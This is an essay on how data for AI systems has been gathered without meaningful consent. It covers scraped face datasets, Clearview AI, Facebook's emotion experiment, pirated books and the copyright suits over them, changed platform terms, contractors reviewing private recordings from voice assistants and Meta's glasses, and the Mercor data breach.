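Labeled Faces in the Wild, a dataset released in 2007, used pictures from the web rather than from photo shoots. *Diversity in Faces* (2019), a paper by IBM researchers, reports that it had 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people, mostly celebrities and public figures. Web pictures cost almost nothing and showed faces in ordinary light and from awkward angles, which photo shoots couldn't easily reproduce. In 2014 Facebook researchers used four million pictures from users' profiles to train a system that recognized faces almost as well as people do, and after that researchers wanted far more faces.

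| Period | Datasets | Average images per dataset | Average people per dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1996 | 5 | 2,032 | 136 |
| 1996–2007 | 37 | 11,250 | 1,641 |
| 2007–2014 | 33 | 46,308 | 4,078 |
| After 2014 | 45 | 2,620,489 | 75,726 |

At FERET's cost per person, photographing 75,726 people would have come to about $410 million, so few researchers could have built the later datasets from photo shoots. Instead of scraping, some researchers persuaded or paid people to send in their own pictures, which is slower and more expensive but keeps consent. Others filmed people in a café or on a university campus. One team searched Google Images for "baby", "kid" and "teenager" to find younger faces. Raji and Fried note that datasets of children rarely had even the parents' consent.

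The averages in the table must leave out the largest collection, a US government test of 14.4 million people. Government tests have drawn on mugshots and visa photographs, so governments as well as scrapers have used faces without asking. People who apply for a visa know that officials will keep their photograph, but few would expect it to be used to test face recognition.

### MS-Celeb-1M, MegaFace and Diversity in Faces

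Three of the scraped datasets became notorious in 2019.

| | MS-Celeb-1M | MegaFace | Diversity in Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by | Microsoft | University of Washington | IBM |
| Images | About 10 million | 4.7 million | About 1 million |
| People | About 100,000 | About 672,000 | Unknown |
| Source | Web pages | Flickr | Flickr |
| Exposed by | Two artists and the Financial Times | The New York Times | NBC News |

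Despite its name, Microsoft's face dataset MS-Celeb-1M included many people who were not celebrities. The artists Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace ran the website MegaPixels, which traced where face datasets came from and who used them. They found journalists, activists and academics in the dataset, including Shoshana Zuboff, who wrote a well-known book attacking surveillance by technology companies. Microsoft took the dataset down in June 2019. It told the Financial Times that it had done so "because the research challenge is over", a reason unrelated to consent, according to *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020).

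Other people already had copies of the withdrawn datasets. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) found a copy on a file-sharing site, where people were still downloading it, and a group at Imperial College London offered a cleaned-up version for a competition. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) cites a finding that researchers used MS-Celeb-1M and the campus footage hundreds of times in the months after their withdrawal. Some researchers added masks to the faces to improve face recognition during the pandemic, according to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022).

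Open use later declined. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found four public software projects still using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, down from 21 in an earlier count. Nobody can make a similar count of copies on companies' own computers.

Being in such a dataset also makes a person slightly easier to recognise. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion* tested a leading open system against more than a million other faces. The system's first guess was correct 79.7% of the time for people in its training data and 75.7% of the time for people who were not. Inclusion can therefore affect the person as well as help a company improve its product.

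The New York Times traced some of the people pictured in MegaFace. Two were children whose mother had put family photographs on Flickr in 2005 and largely forgotten about them. The university stopped distributing the dataset in 2020.

IBM said it made Diversity in Faces to reduce bias. Earlier systems had worked worse on women with dark skin, by up to 30% in one test that Raji and Fried cite, and a more varied set of faces might help. This is a better purpose than most, but fairer recognition helps people with dark skin only where being recognised is good for them. It may harm them if the police use it to watch their neighbourhood.

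IBM also pointed out that the Flickr photographs carried Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse them. The licences answer a photographer's complaint about ownership, but not a privacy complaint from someone in the picture. Photographers could ask IBM to remove their pictures, but IBM did not publish a list of which ones it had, so NBC News built a tool that let Flickr users check whether theirs were included.

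Illinois requires companies to get written consent before they collect scans of people's faces. Two residents sued Microsoft and Amazon under this law because the companies had obtained IBM's dataset. In 2022 a federal judge in Seattle ruled for both companies because their conduct had too little connection with Illinois. IBM had left the general face recognition business in 2020.

Artists also exposed ImageNet, a much larger collection of web pictures that includes people. In 2019 Trevor Paglen and Kate Crawford put a program online that labelled visitors' selfies with ImageNet's own categories, some of which were racist or insulting. ImageNet's makers audited 2,832 categories of people and planned to remove all 1,593 (56%) that they found potentially offensive.

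### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, copied photographs from social networks and other websites to build a search engine for faces. A police officer uploads a picture of a stranger, and the program returns matching pictures with links to the pages they came from. Most people first heard of the company in January 2020, when The New York Times reported that it had more than three billion images. Clearview has since said it has more than 50 billion.

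Clearview says the photographs were public and its searches help the police catch criminals and find abused children. Public benefit is a stronger argument here than in most cases of scraping, because an investigator with a picture of an unknown child may have no other lead. But that argument supports only a service for serious crimes, and Clearview had let shops and other private businesses try its program. In 2022 Clearview settled a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union and agreed to stop selling access to most private companies in the United States.

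To settle a separate class action, brought mainly under the Illinois law, Clearview offered the people in its database a 23% stake in the company, worth about $52 million, because it could not afford large damages. They would have received more if Clearview did well, so they stood to gain from the success of a business they objected to. Shared among ten million people, $52 million comes to about $5 each before legal fees.

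An appeals court threw out the settlement in July 2026. People outside Illinois had weaker claims and would have received less, and the court called their benefits "meager", according to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*. Nobody representing them had signalled agreement before the lower court approved the deal. The judges also thought the deal largely served to preserve the lawyers' chance of a large fee, Bilyk (2026) reports in *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn’t represent everyone involved, judges say*. More than six years after the news broke, most of the people in the database have received nothing.

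In 2022 Britain's data protection regulator fined Clearview £7.5 million and ordered it to delete British residents' data. The company has fought the decision since then, partly by arguing that its customers are foreign police forces. Privacy International, which took part in the case, replied that working for foreign police does not exempt a company from British law (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). A three-day hearing in the Court of Appeal began on 19 October 2026. Clearview also argues that its program does not monitor anyone's behaviour and that an order to delete the data could end the business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). The claim about the business may well be true, but it mainly shows how much Clearview depends on people who never agreed to take part.

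### Facebook's experiment on emotions

For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their news feeds. It hid some posts with positive words from one group and some with negative words from another, then counted the positive and negative words in each group's own posts. Those who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand and slightly more negative words. The researchers concluded that emotions can spread between people who never meet.

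The public found out in June 2014, when Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics published the results. Facebook never told the individual users that they had taken part.

The paper said that the experiment was consistent with Facebook's data use policy, and that users had given informed consent by accepting the policy when they opened an account. Forbes then reported that Facebook had not added the word "research" to its policy until May 2012, four months after the experiment. The word would have made little difference, because someone who agrees to "research" still doesn't know that a company may try to make them sadder. The journal later published a statement of concern that the experiment might not have fully followed the principles of informed consent. Kramer apologised for the anxiety the research had caused and wrote that its benefits might not have justified that anxiety.

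Facebook's defenders reasonably argued that the company decides every day what to put in people's feeds, and that hardly anyone objects when it does so to sell more ads. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer pointed out that people often object more to an experiment comparing two practices than to either practice on its own. If Facebook may show people either feed, it seems odd to forbid it from testing which one makes them unhappy.

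The researchers could still have told all 689,003 Facebook users afterwards, as research ethics requires where appropriate, just by putting a message in their feeds. These users also had a different complaint from people in a face dataset. They objected mainly to someone tampering with their moods for a study they didn't know about. Software counted the words in their posts, so nobody had to read them, and the users lost no property.

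### Cambridge Analytica

In 2014 about 270,000 people took a personality quiz through a Facebook app that collected data for Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy. Facebook's rules at the time let the app collect information about their friends too, so it obtained the data of up to 87 million people, almost none of whom had agreed to this. The consultancy used the data to target political messages. Most of those affected learned of it in 2018, from newspaper reports based on a former employee's account.

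In October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Facebook's owner, Meta, to pay the state $25 billion in a case linked to Cambridge Analytica. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta Ordered To Pay Record $25 Billion in Cambridge Analytica-Linked Case* (2026), a jury had found 43.9 million privacy violations, and the judge reduced the total from $219.5 billion, or from $5,000 per violation to about $570. A few months earlier Meta had agreed to pay $18 billion to settle 48 other states' claims, some of which were about Cambridge Analytica, as AFP's *Judge orders Meta to pay $25 bn to New Mexico* (2026) reports. Civil penalties like these normally go to the state rather than to the people whose data a company misused.

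### Text from the web

Developers of language models collected text much as others had collected faces, and few of the people who wrote it knew. When OpenAI described GPT-3 in 2020, it named Common Crawl, an archive of public web pages, but identified two collections of books only as Books1 and Books2. In 2023 The Washington Post published a tool for searching the websites in C4, a filtered part of Common Crawl, which let bloggers look for their own sites.

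People whose recipes or software tips are in the archive can complain mainly about ownership, but web pages also contain private details such as people's addresses, illnesses and family quarrels. In 2020 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, to generate a large amount of text and picked out 1,800 passages that looked memorised. They confirmed that 604 came from the model's training data, including one that gave a real person's name, email address, telephone number and postal address.

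Developers answer that they now filter out personal details before training and teach models to refuse requests for them. Filters are good at catching details in a regular format, such as telephone numbers, but much less effective on something like a widow's forum post about her husband's last weeks, which might contain no names and still identify the couple to anyone who knew them.

### Pirated books

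Books are valuable for training because they contain long stretches of carefully edited prose. Books3, a part of The Pile, contained nearly 200,000 pirated books. Many authors learned that theirs were included when The Atlantic published a searchable list in 2023. Some companies also used shadow libraries, websites such as LibGen and Anna's Archive that offer pirated copies of millions of books.

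The authors complain almost entirely about ownership, since they had published the books for anyone to read. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of US Copyright Litigation v. AI companies* (2026) counted 128 American copyright suits against AI companies by July 2026.

The companies' main defence is fair use, a rule of American law that allows some copying without permission. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original. They are more likely to accept the defence if the use is transformative, meaning that it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original.

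| Case | Material | Ruling on training | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross | Summaries of points of law | Not fair use | Upheld on appeal in September |
| Bartz v. Anthropic | Books | Fair use, but keeping a library of pirated copies was not | $1.5 billion settlement approved in July |
| Kadrey v. Meta | Books | Fair use on the evidence in the case | Claim about sharing pirated copies still open |
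| OpenAI litigation | Books and news | None yet | Judge considering whether to decide without a trial |

The Anthropic settlement compensates authors for piracy, not for training. AP (2026) reports that the company will pay about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and that authors or publishers have claimed 91% of them. Judge William Alsup had ruled in 2025 that Anthropic could lawfully buy printed books, scan them and train on the scans. If Anthropic had bought one copy of each book in the settlement at $20, it would have spent less than $10 million, and an author would have earned the royalty on a single sale even if she hated a model learning from her novel.

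Some authors objected that $1.5 billion was too little, but the judge who gave final approval disagreed, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). The payment of $3,000 per work is four times the usual minimum award for infringement ($750) and 2% of the maximum for deliberate infringement ($150,000). The settlement also left out books whose copyright was not registered in the United States in time, which excluded many foreign and self-published authors.

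Meta won its case because the thirteen authors suing it offered no useful evidence that its model could flood the market with competing works. The ruling may not help other companies, since Judge Vince Chhabria thought this kind of harm would often make training on copyrighted books illegal. Contreras (2026), a law professor, summarises the outcome as a finding of fair use "due to poor lawyering". Alsup had rejected the same theory of harm, comparing it to a complaint that schools teach children to write well. Chhabria considered that a bad comparison because one person can use a model to produce competing books in a tiny fraction of the usual time.

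Chhabria was just as unimpressed by the argument that the public would lose a valuable technology if copyright owners won. He expected companies that hoped to earn billions from their models to find a way to pay for the books.

Meta still faces legal claims over how it obtained the books. It used BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file usually also upload parts of it to others, so the authors accuse Meta of distributing pirated books as well as copying them. Meta replies that the uploading was "part-and-parcel" of a fair use, according to Van der Sar's *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense*. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026) reports that on 19 October 2026 a magistrate judge ordered Meta to name everyone who decided to download the shadow libraries and to explain how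 it had acquired nine terabytes of such data that it later deleted. The first trial, in a case brought by the publisher Entrepreneur Media, is set for 3 May 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026).

Paid data work can depend on material taken without consent, as it did in the Ross case. Ross Intelligence, which was building a search engine for lawyers, bought about 25,000 sets of legal questions and answers from another company. That company's lawyers had written them using summaries from Westlaw, a database that Thomson Reuters owns. The lawyers knew what they were producing and were paid for it, but Thomson Reuters had not agreed to the use of its summaries.

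The appeals court's decision on AI training was the first of its kind, but Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) stresses that Ross's program did not generate new text. The court treated the dispute as an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*. The ruling is a better precedent against a company that copies a rival to compete with it than against the maker of a general chatbot. Authors Alliance, which favours broad fair use, thinks the court misapplied to the summaries the rule that copyright does not protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea (*Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, 2026).

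The largest dispute is in New York, where Judge Sidney Stein oversees a group of cases against OpenAI and Microsoft. The publishers claim rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI says its models learn from the works instead of reproducing them, while the publishers say OpenAI copied the works without a licence and used them to make competing products. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on 6 November. The US Justice Department has backed OpenAI. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, argues that a market for training licences already exists and that knowingly using pirated copies should count heavily against a company.

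OpenAI's expert searched 20 million chats and found only 24 that reproduced text word for word, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That is about one in 830,000, but at that rate a billion chats would still include about 1,200. The figure is good evidence that ChatGPT seldom reproduces whole passages, but it doesn't address the harm to a newspaper that loses readers because ChatGPT paraphrases the news.

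The case has also raised a privacy problem. The court made OpenAI give the newspapers' lawyers 20 million of its users' chats, with identifying details removed, and the users could not refuse.

### New terms for old posts

Social networks and chatbot companies already hold what their users wrote, so they don't need to scrape it. They do need permission to train on it, and several have tried to get that permission by changing their terms or settings.

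In September 2024, 404 Media reported that LinkedIn had begun using members' data to train AI before it updated its terms to say so. The setting was on unless members turned it off. X similarly used users' posts to train its chatbot, Grok. Ireland's data protection regulator took X to court, and X agreed not to use posts it had collected from Europeans that summer. Reddit sold Google access to its users' posts in a deal reportedly worth $60 million a year.

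In 2025 Meta began training AI on the public posts of adult users in the European Union, including posts from many years earlier. It relied on a provision of European law that lets a company use personal data without consent for a "legitimate interest", provided that people's own interests and rights do not outweigh it. A consumer group asked a court in Cologne to stop Meta, but the court refused.

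Anthropic changed the terms for its chatbot, Claude, in August 2025. It had not trained on ordinary customers' chats by default, but under the new terms it would unless people switched off a setting, and it would keep the chats for up to five years instead of 30 days. The change covered only new chats and old ones that people reopened, so Anthropic treated old conversations better than Meta treated old posts. Someone who clicked "accept" in a hurry could still agree to training without noticing.

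These companies told users about the change and gave them a way to refuse, which nobody did for the novelists in Books3. But people who have died or forgotten their account can't refuse, and neither can a child whose aunt posts about her.

Most of the objections are about privacy and broken expectations. Users generally keep the copyright in their posts but give the company a broad licence to use them, so a claim based on ownership would be weak. In February 2024 America's Federal Trade Commission warned that a company might break consumer law if it quietly changed its terms to allow new uses of data it had already collected. The commission was concerned with whether the company had kept the promise it made when it collected the data, regardless of who owned it.

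### The records of failed companies

Developers who build simulated workplaces for models want to know how real ones operate, and they can learn this from the records of companies that have closed. Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives*, drawing on Forbes reporting, describes how start-ups that are shutting down sell their internal messages for AI training. SimpleClosure, a firm that handles closures, runs a marketplace for such records called Asset Hub. According to index.vn, the firm says it handled nearly 100 deals in a year, at $10,000 to $100,000 each. The total would be between $1 million and $10 million, which is small compared with the revenue of a vendor such as Mercor.

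Demand for this sort of training is likely to grow. TechSpot reports that Anthropic's leaders have discussed spending up to $1 billion on it. beSpacific's *AI’s New Training Data* describes one product, Roots, in which models practise office work inside an imaginary holding company.

In an earlier case, an American regulator published the emails of Enron employees as part of an investigation after the energy company collapsed. Researchers turned about half a million of them, from some 150 people, into a dataset that later went into The Pile. The emails include private matters unrelated to the company's fraud, and most of the people who wrote them had done nothing wrong.

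Employers normally own what their staff write at work, so a company can sell its Slack archive to an AI developer. But employees who knew their manager could read their messages did not necessarily expect an AI developer to read them too. They may have told a colleague about a miscarriage, or complained about a customer who also appears in the archive.

SimpleClosure says it removes all personally identifiable information. That is hard to do for a start-up of fifteen people, where anyone who remembers the company will recognise the only accountant. With so few people, the seller could also email every former employee in an afternoon to ask for consent, leave out the messages of anyone who refused, and give the others a share of the money.

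### Data colonialism

Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias call this pattern "data colonialism" in their book *The Costs of Connection* (2019). They argue that companies now treat people's lives as a raw material that is there for the taking, just as European colonisers treated land and minerals. They compare terms of service to the *Requerimiento*, a declaration that Spanish conquerors read aloud to indigenous people, in a language they didn't understand, before claiming their land.

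Critics object that colonialism killed and enslaved people, and that comparing data collection to it makes those crimes seem smaller. Couldry and Mejias accept that data collection involves nothing like the same violence and say they are comparing how each system takes resources. Even on that point the comparison is imperfect, because people who lose their land can't use it any more, whereas a novelist still has her novel after a company copies it. The novel may lose value, though, if readers turn to a model instead.

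The idea is also too broad to separate the people who suffered most from those who lost little. It covers an American professor whose face is in MS-Celeb-1M, a child in a family album, and a Kenyan who labels data for a foreign company. The Kenyan has the clearest link to colonial history, but that worker supplied the data knowingly, and the complaint is about pay and conditions.

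## When data workers see private recordings, and when they are recorded themselves

Some data workers have to watch or listen to private recordings of people who never agreed to share them. The workers often can't warn these people, refuse the task or talk about it afterwards. Vendors also record the workers, through video interviews, identity checks and software that takes screenshots.

### Contractors who listened to voice assistants

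In 2019 reporters revealed that Amazon, Google and Apple had people checking recordings from their voice assistants. When an assistant detects a wake word such as "Alexa", it records the request that follows and sends it to the company. Reviewers compare what the person said with how the software interpreted it, so that engineers can correct the software's errors.

Bloomberg reported that some of Amazon's reviewers got through as many as 1,000 clips in a nine-hour shift, or one every 32 seconds. Two reviewers in Romania heard what they believed was a sexual assault. They said Amazon told them it wasn't the company's job to interfere. Amazon said it had procedures for distressing recordings.

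The Belgian broadcaster VRT listened to more than 1,000 Google recordings that a contractor had passed on. In 153 of them nobody had spoken the wake word, so the device had started recording by mistake. Those users may have accepted terms that allowed review, but they hadn't chosen to tell Google anything. A contractor who checked recordings from Apple's Siri assistant told The Guardian they had heard medical details, drug deals and couples having sex.

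Apple said that people reviewed less than 1% of requests. It suspended the reviews, apologised, and resumed them only for users who opted in, but about 300 contractors in Ireland lost their jobs. Apple later agreed to pay $95 million to settle a lawsuit over accidental recordings, while denying wrongdoing.

### Pictures from test vacuum cleaners

In December 2022 MIT Technology Review described 15 pictures that test versions of a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner had taken inside people's homes. One showed a woman on the toilet and another showed a child. The manufacturer, iRobot, had sent the pictures to Scale AI for labelling, to help its robots learn to recognise what was in front of them. Labellers in Venezuela then posted the pictures in closed online groups.

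iRobot replied that the pictures came from special development robots, which carried a bright green sticker warning of video recording. Employees and paid testers had signed agreements acknowledging that the robots would send video to the company for training. iRobot left it to them to keep anything sensitive, including children, out of the robot's way.

The testers had therefore agreed to much more than the owner of an ordinary vacuum cleaner would have. But several later told the magazine they hadn't realised that people would look at the pictures. If the agreement didn't make this clear, it failed the test the Belmont commission suggested for medical research, which is whether volunteers are told what a reasonable volunteer would want to know. Testers also couldn't consent on behalf of visiting friends.

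The labellers who posted the pictures wronged the people in them, regardless of what the testers had signed. The labellers may only have wanted advice on a difficult label, but this case is a good reason to forbid workers from sharing what they see.

### Private footage from Meta's glasses

Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses have a camera and microphones, and wearers can ask the company's assistant, Meta AI, about what they see. Meta sold more than seven million pairs in 2025, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw*. On 27 February 2026 the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten, working with the Kenyan journalist Naipanoi Lepapa, reported that staff at Sama in Nairobi were labelling private footage from the glasses.

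The workers described people undressing, using the toilet and having sex, and said they could also see bank cards. In one clip, which Futurism recounts, a man puts his glasses on a bedside table and leaves the room, and his wife comes in and changes her clothes. *Meta promised it wouldn’t spy on you with its AI smart glasses* (Gioino, 2026) quotes another worker, who thought that people filmed in the bathroom didn't know they were being filmed, because "if they knew they wouldn't be recording". Even if only one pair in a thousand accidentally recorded one such scene a year, the seven million pairs sold in 2025 would produce 7,000 of these recordings annually.

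Meta said it filtered the footage for privacy before contractors saw it. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the workers said the face-blurring filter often failed. Both may be right, since a filter can work on most clips and still miss many faces. Blurring someone's face doesn't make it acceptable to show a stranger the rest of their body.

The Next Web reports that the workers had no way to contact the people in the footage or to report a clip that seemed to have been recorded by accident, and that they risked their jobs if they refused to label it. Michael Asia described the same problem with the pornography he tagged. A button for reporting private clips would let workers skip them and Meta delete them, and Meta would lose very little useful data.

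### Investigations and lawsuits

In the United States, two users, Gina Bartone and Mateo Canu, sued Meta and the maker of the glasses on 4 March. They accuse the companies of advertising the glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you" without disclosing that workers in Kenya would label the footage. On 31 August their lawyers added to the suit people who had never worn the glasses but appeared in recordings. In *‘Feeding the beast’* (Hong, 2026), Meta said it disagreed with the allegations and would fight them. No court has ruled on the allegations.

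The Oversight Lab, a digital rights group in Nairobi, asked Kenya's data protection regulator on 6 March to investigate Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses. *Kenya Opens Probe Into Meta Ray-Ban Smart Glasses Over Privacy* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the regulator had opened an investigation on its own initiative by the end of the month. The Oversight Lab wanted an answer within 90 days, Innovation Village reports, but the data commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, promised only to announce the outcome when the investigation ended. In a letter that Nation quotes, Kassait says the investigation covers both the privacy of the glasses and the use of personal data to train Meta AI.

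Britain's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), called the reports "concerning" and wrote to Meta for an explanation. When someone asked to see this correspondence, the ICO refused, and its log entry, *IC-487988-F4L7* (2026), records only that it withheld the information. The public still doesn't know how Meta explained the footage to the ICO, though a regulator may have a good reason to keep letters private during an inquiry.

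### Why Meta ended its contract with Sama

Meta ended its glasses contract with Sama within seven weeks of the newspapers' report, and on 16 April Sama gave 1,108 employees six days' notice that they would lose their jobs. Meta, Sama and a leader of the workers' movement each gave a different explanation.

Meta told the BBC that Sama's services "don’t meet our standards", according to WeeTracker's *Kenyan Data Workers Who Flagged Meta Smart Glasses Sex Videos Fired* (2026). Meta did not specify the standards or say when it had found that Sama failed to meet them. Sama said it was "surprised and disappointed" and that Meta had never told it of any problems. Annepeace Alwala, the head of Sama in Kenya, told TechCabal that "client programmes evolve" and that this is normal in the industry. Naftali Wambalo, a co-founder of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, said Meta was punishing workers for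 speaking out and was really enforcing "standards of secrecy".

The Kenyan site HapaKenya mentions speculation that Meta wanted to distance itself from Kenya because of the new investigation and the lawsuits by former Facebook moderators. That is possible, but the moderators' cases continue whether or not Sama works for Meta.

Meta's and Wambalo's explanations may both be true. If Sama's staff broke a confidentiality rule by talking to journalists, Meta may have ended the contract for that reason, as Wambalo says, and described the breach as a failure to meet its standards. A failure to protect the people in the footage would be a less convincing reason, because Meta says it filtered the footage before contractors reviewed it. Meta could settle much of the argument by saying which standard Sama failed to meet.

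The timing supports Wambalo's claim but doesn't prove it, since Meta might already have been unhappy with Sama's work. Whatever Meta's reason, most of those who lost their jobs had probably never spoken to a journalist. Workers at other vendors could reasonably conclude that if they speak out, they and their colleagues may lose their jobs. Ending the contract also didn't by itself help the people in the footage, because Meta could send similar recordings to another vendor.

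### What the wearers agreed to

Meta says photos and videos stay on the wearer's device unless the wearer shares them, according to DIGIT. But using Meta AI counts as sharing. Someone who asks the glasses to read a letter sends Meta a picture of it. Under Meta's terms, its review of people's interactions with AI "can be automated or manual".

Meta's *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025) discloses more about sound. It says that Meta stores voice recordings by default and that "trained reviewers" may listen to them, with the pitch changed to protect the speaker. Meta keeps most recordings for up to a year. If its software detects that the wearer started a recording by accident, Meta deletes it within 90 days of detection. Wearers can delete recordings sooner, but those who want none stored have to give up voice control, The Decoder reports.

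Brian Hall, a privacy lawyer, told Gioino that Meta's policy probably doesn't explicitly rule out such reviews. That may protect Meta in court, but it is weak evidence of informed consent, because people who understood that a worker might watch probably wouldn't have taken the glasses into the bathroom. The advertising made the misunderstanding more likely by promising wearers control.

In September 2026, Meta said it would stop training its AI on visual data from its glasses if the wearer opted out (Bell, 2026, *Meta will stop training its AI on 'visual data'*). This is an improvement for wearers who find the setting, but it gives no choice to the other people the glasses record, such as a wife in the bedroom.

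### What bystanders could have agreed to

Even a wearer who understood everything could not consent for the people in front of the camera.

| Person | What the person could have known | Consent to a worker watching? |
|---|---|---|
| A wearer who asks Meta AI about a letter | Meta's terms allow people to review the request | Yes, if the wearer understood the terms |
| A wearer who records by accident | The terms, but not that the glasses were recording | No |
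| A partner who undresses near the glasses | At most, that the glasses have a camera | No |
| A stranger who sees the recording light and smiles | The camera is on | No, only to being filmed |
| A stranger who misses the light | Nothing | No |

The light is a small white LED on the frame. In a study by HateAid, a German organisation that campaigns for a ban on the glasses, 61% of adults did not correctly recognise it as a recording signal, and 65% could not confidently tell the glasses from ordinary ones (Soares (2026), in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage*). A regulator that tested the glasses also found the light unreliable.

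That regulator, Hamburg's data protection commissioner, took a first-generation pair apart and published a 53-page report on 10 September, summarised in PPC Land (2026). The commissioner found that the light was almost invisible outdoors. The glasses checked for a covered light only at the start of a video, so a wearer could cover it a moment later and keep filming. On second-generation glasses, the light did not come on when the wearer merely talked to Meta AI about the surroundings.

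European data protection law doesn't apply to purely private activities, such as filming a grandchild's birthday. The Hamburg regulator argues that wearers lose this exemption once Meta may train on their footage, because the footage then serves a company's purpose as well as their own. In its view, the wearer and Meta are jointly responsible for any data about other people, and both need a legal basis for using it.

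Consent can't provide that basis if bystanders don't know what is happening. A wearer would have to tell them about the recording and its possible use for AI, perhaps aloud or with a sign. The alternative is "legitimate interest", which a court in Cologne let Meta rely on to train AI on public posts. Hamburg's regulator distinguishes that case because the people affected had Meta accounts, had chosen to post publicly, and could object before training began, whereas none of this need be true of someone who walks past a pair of glasses.

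The regulator sees a possible exception for blind wearers, who may need the glasses to find their way or recognise an object. This exception supports using the assistant more than letting Meta keep the data, because a blind person's need for help on a street doesn't justify training on the faces of everyone there.

The rules may become looser. EU governments want the law to name AI training as a possible legitimate interest. They also rejected the European Commission's proposal for an unconditional right to object, so a company could in some circumstances keep using someone's data despite an objection. Either version of the right would do little for people who never learn they were filmed.

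Dutch campaign groups asked an Amsterdam court on 26 November to halt sales of the glasses and stop Meta from training AI on recordings of people in the Netherlands. Soares expects a ruling by 24 December. A ban on training would remove one reason to send the footage to labellers, but people could still secretly film strangers and post the videos.

Meta is also testing glasses that would record sound continuously and take a photo every few seconds, so that wearers could later ask about things they had seen. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that executives have discussed leaving the recording light off in this mode. Meta would not store the raw recordings, which should keep them away from labellers, but bystanders would be even less likely to know they were being recorded.

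### What vendors record about their workers

Data vendors collect a great deal of information about their workers. Katya went through an interview and a background check at Mercor. Vendors also use monitoring software, which typically logs the programs and websites a person uses and may take a screenshot every few minutes.

Vendors defend these checks mainly as protection against fraud. The reasons are better for some records than for others.

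| Record | Why a vendor may need it | When the vendor could delete it |
|---|---|---|
| Video interview | To judge an applicant's skills, and later confirm that the same person does the work | Soon after rejecting the applicant, or when the contract ends |
| Passport and face scan | To stop people from selling or lending their accounts | After confirming the person's identity |
| Background check | To confirm qualifications and look for a criminal record | After recording the result |
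| Bank and tax details | To pay the worker and report the payment | When tax law allows |
| Screenshots | To check hours and catch workers who paste in a chatbot's answer or leak a client's tasks | After paying for the work |

Screenshots are the hardest to justify because they collect so much by accident. If the software takes one every ten minutes and someone works 30 hours a week for three months, the vendor ends up with about 2,300 pictures of the worker's screen. Most probably show a rubric, but some may show a bank balance or a message from a friend. The friend is in a similar position to the bystander near the glasses, because only the worker agreed to the software.

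### The Mercor breach

In March 2026 hackers stole about four terabytes of data from Mercor. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) describes how they got in. A group called TeamPCP attacked Trivy, a program that checks software for security flaws, and used it to steal the login details of someone who maintained LiteLLM, a free tool that connects programs to AI models. The group then published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which were available for about 40 minutes. Any company that installed one risked giving the hackers its passwords and access keys.

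Mercor said it was "one of thousands of companies" that the attack affected. The contractors could have done nothing to prevent it.

According to court filings and the hackers' claims, the stolen material consisted of three terabytes of interview videos and identity documents, 939 gigabytes of computer code, and a 211-gigabyte database of users. The breach may have exposed the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people. Three terabytes would average about 75 megabytes per person, enough for a short video interview and a passport scan. Another hacking group, Lapsus$, also claimed responsibility and offered the data for sale.

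People can change a stolen password in a minute, but they can't change their face, and changing a Social Security number is difficult. An applicant who did one interview and never got any work could face the same risk of identity theft as someone who had earned thousands of dollars.

Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running. Mercor's files may also have revealed how the AI companies chose and graded their training data, which the companies keep secret. A pause protects these secrets, but hourly contractors earn nothing from a paused project, so some people may have had their personal data exposed and also lost their income.

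Lisa Gill filed the first class action on 1 April, accusing Mercor of failing to protect people's data adequately. *Ananthula v. Mercor* followed on 21 April. Hausfeld, one of the law firms that brought the second suit, has a web page, *Mercor Data Breach*, with the fullest list of what Mercor allegedly held. The list includes recorded interviews, facial biometrics, background checks, bank and tax records, and screenshots that the monitoring program Insightful took on workers' own devices. The firm is looking for more clients, and Mercor may dispute its allegations.

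The *Ananthula* suit also alleges that, before the breach, Mercor used AI to score people and showed the results to clients, without giving them a meaningful way to see, correct or challenge their profiles. The claim relies partly on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an American law that covers some background reports used in hiring as well as credit reports. If the allegation is true, better security would not have prevented this use of the data.

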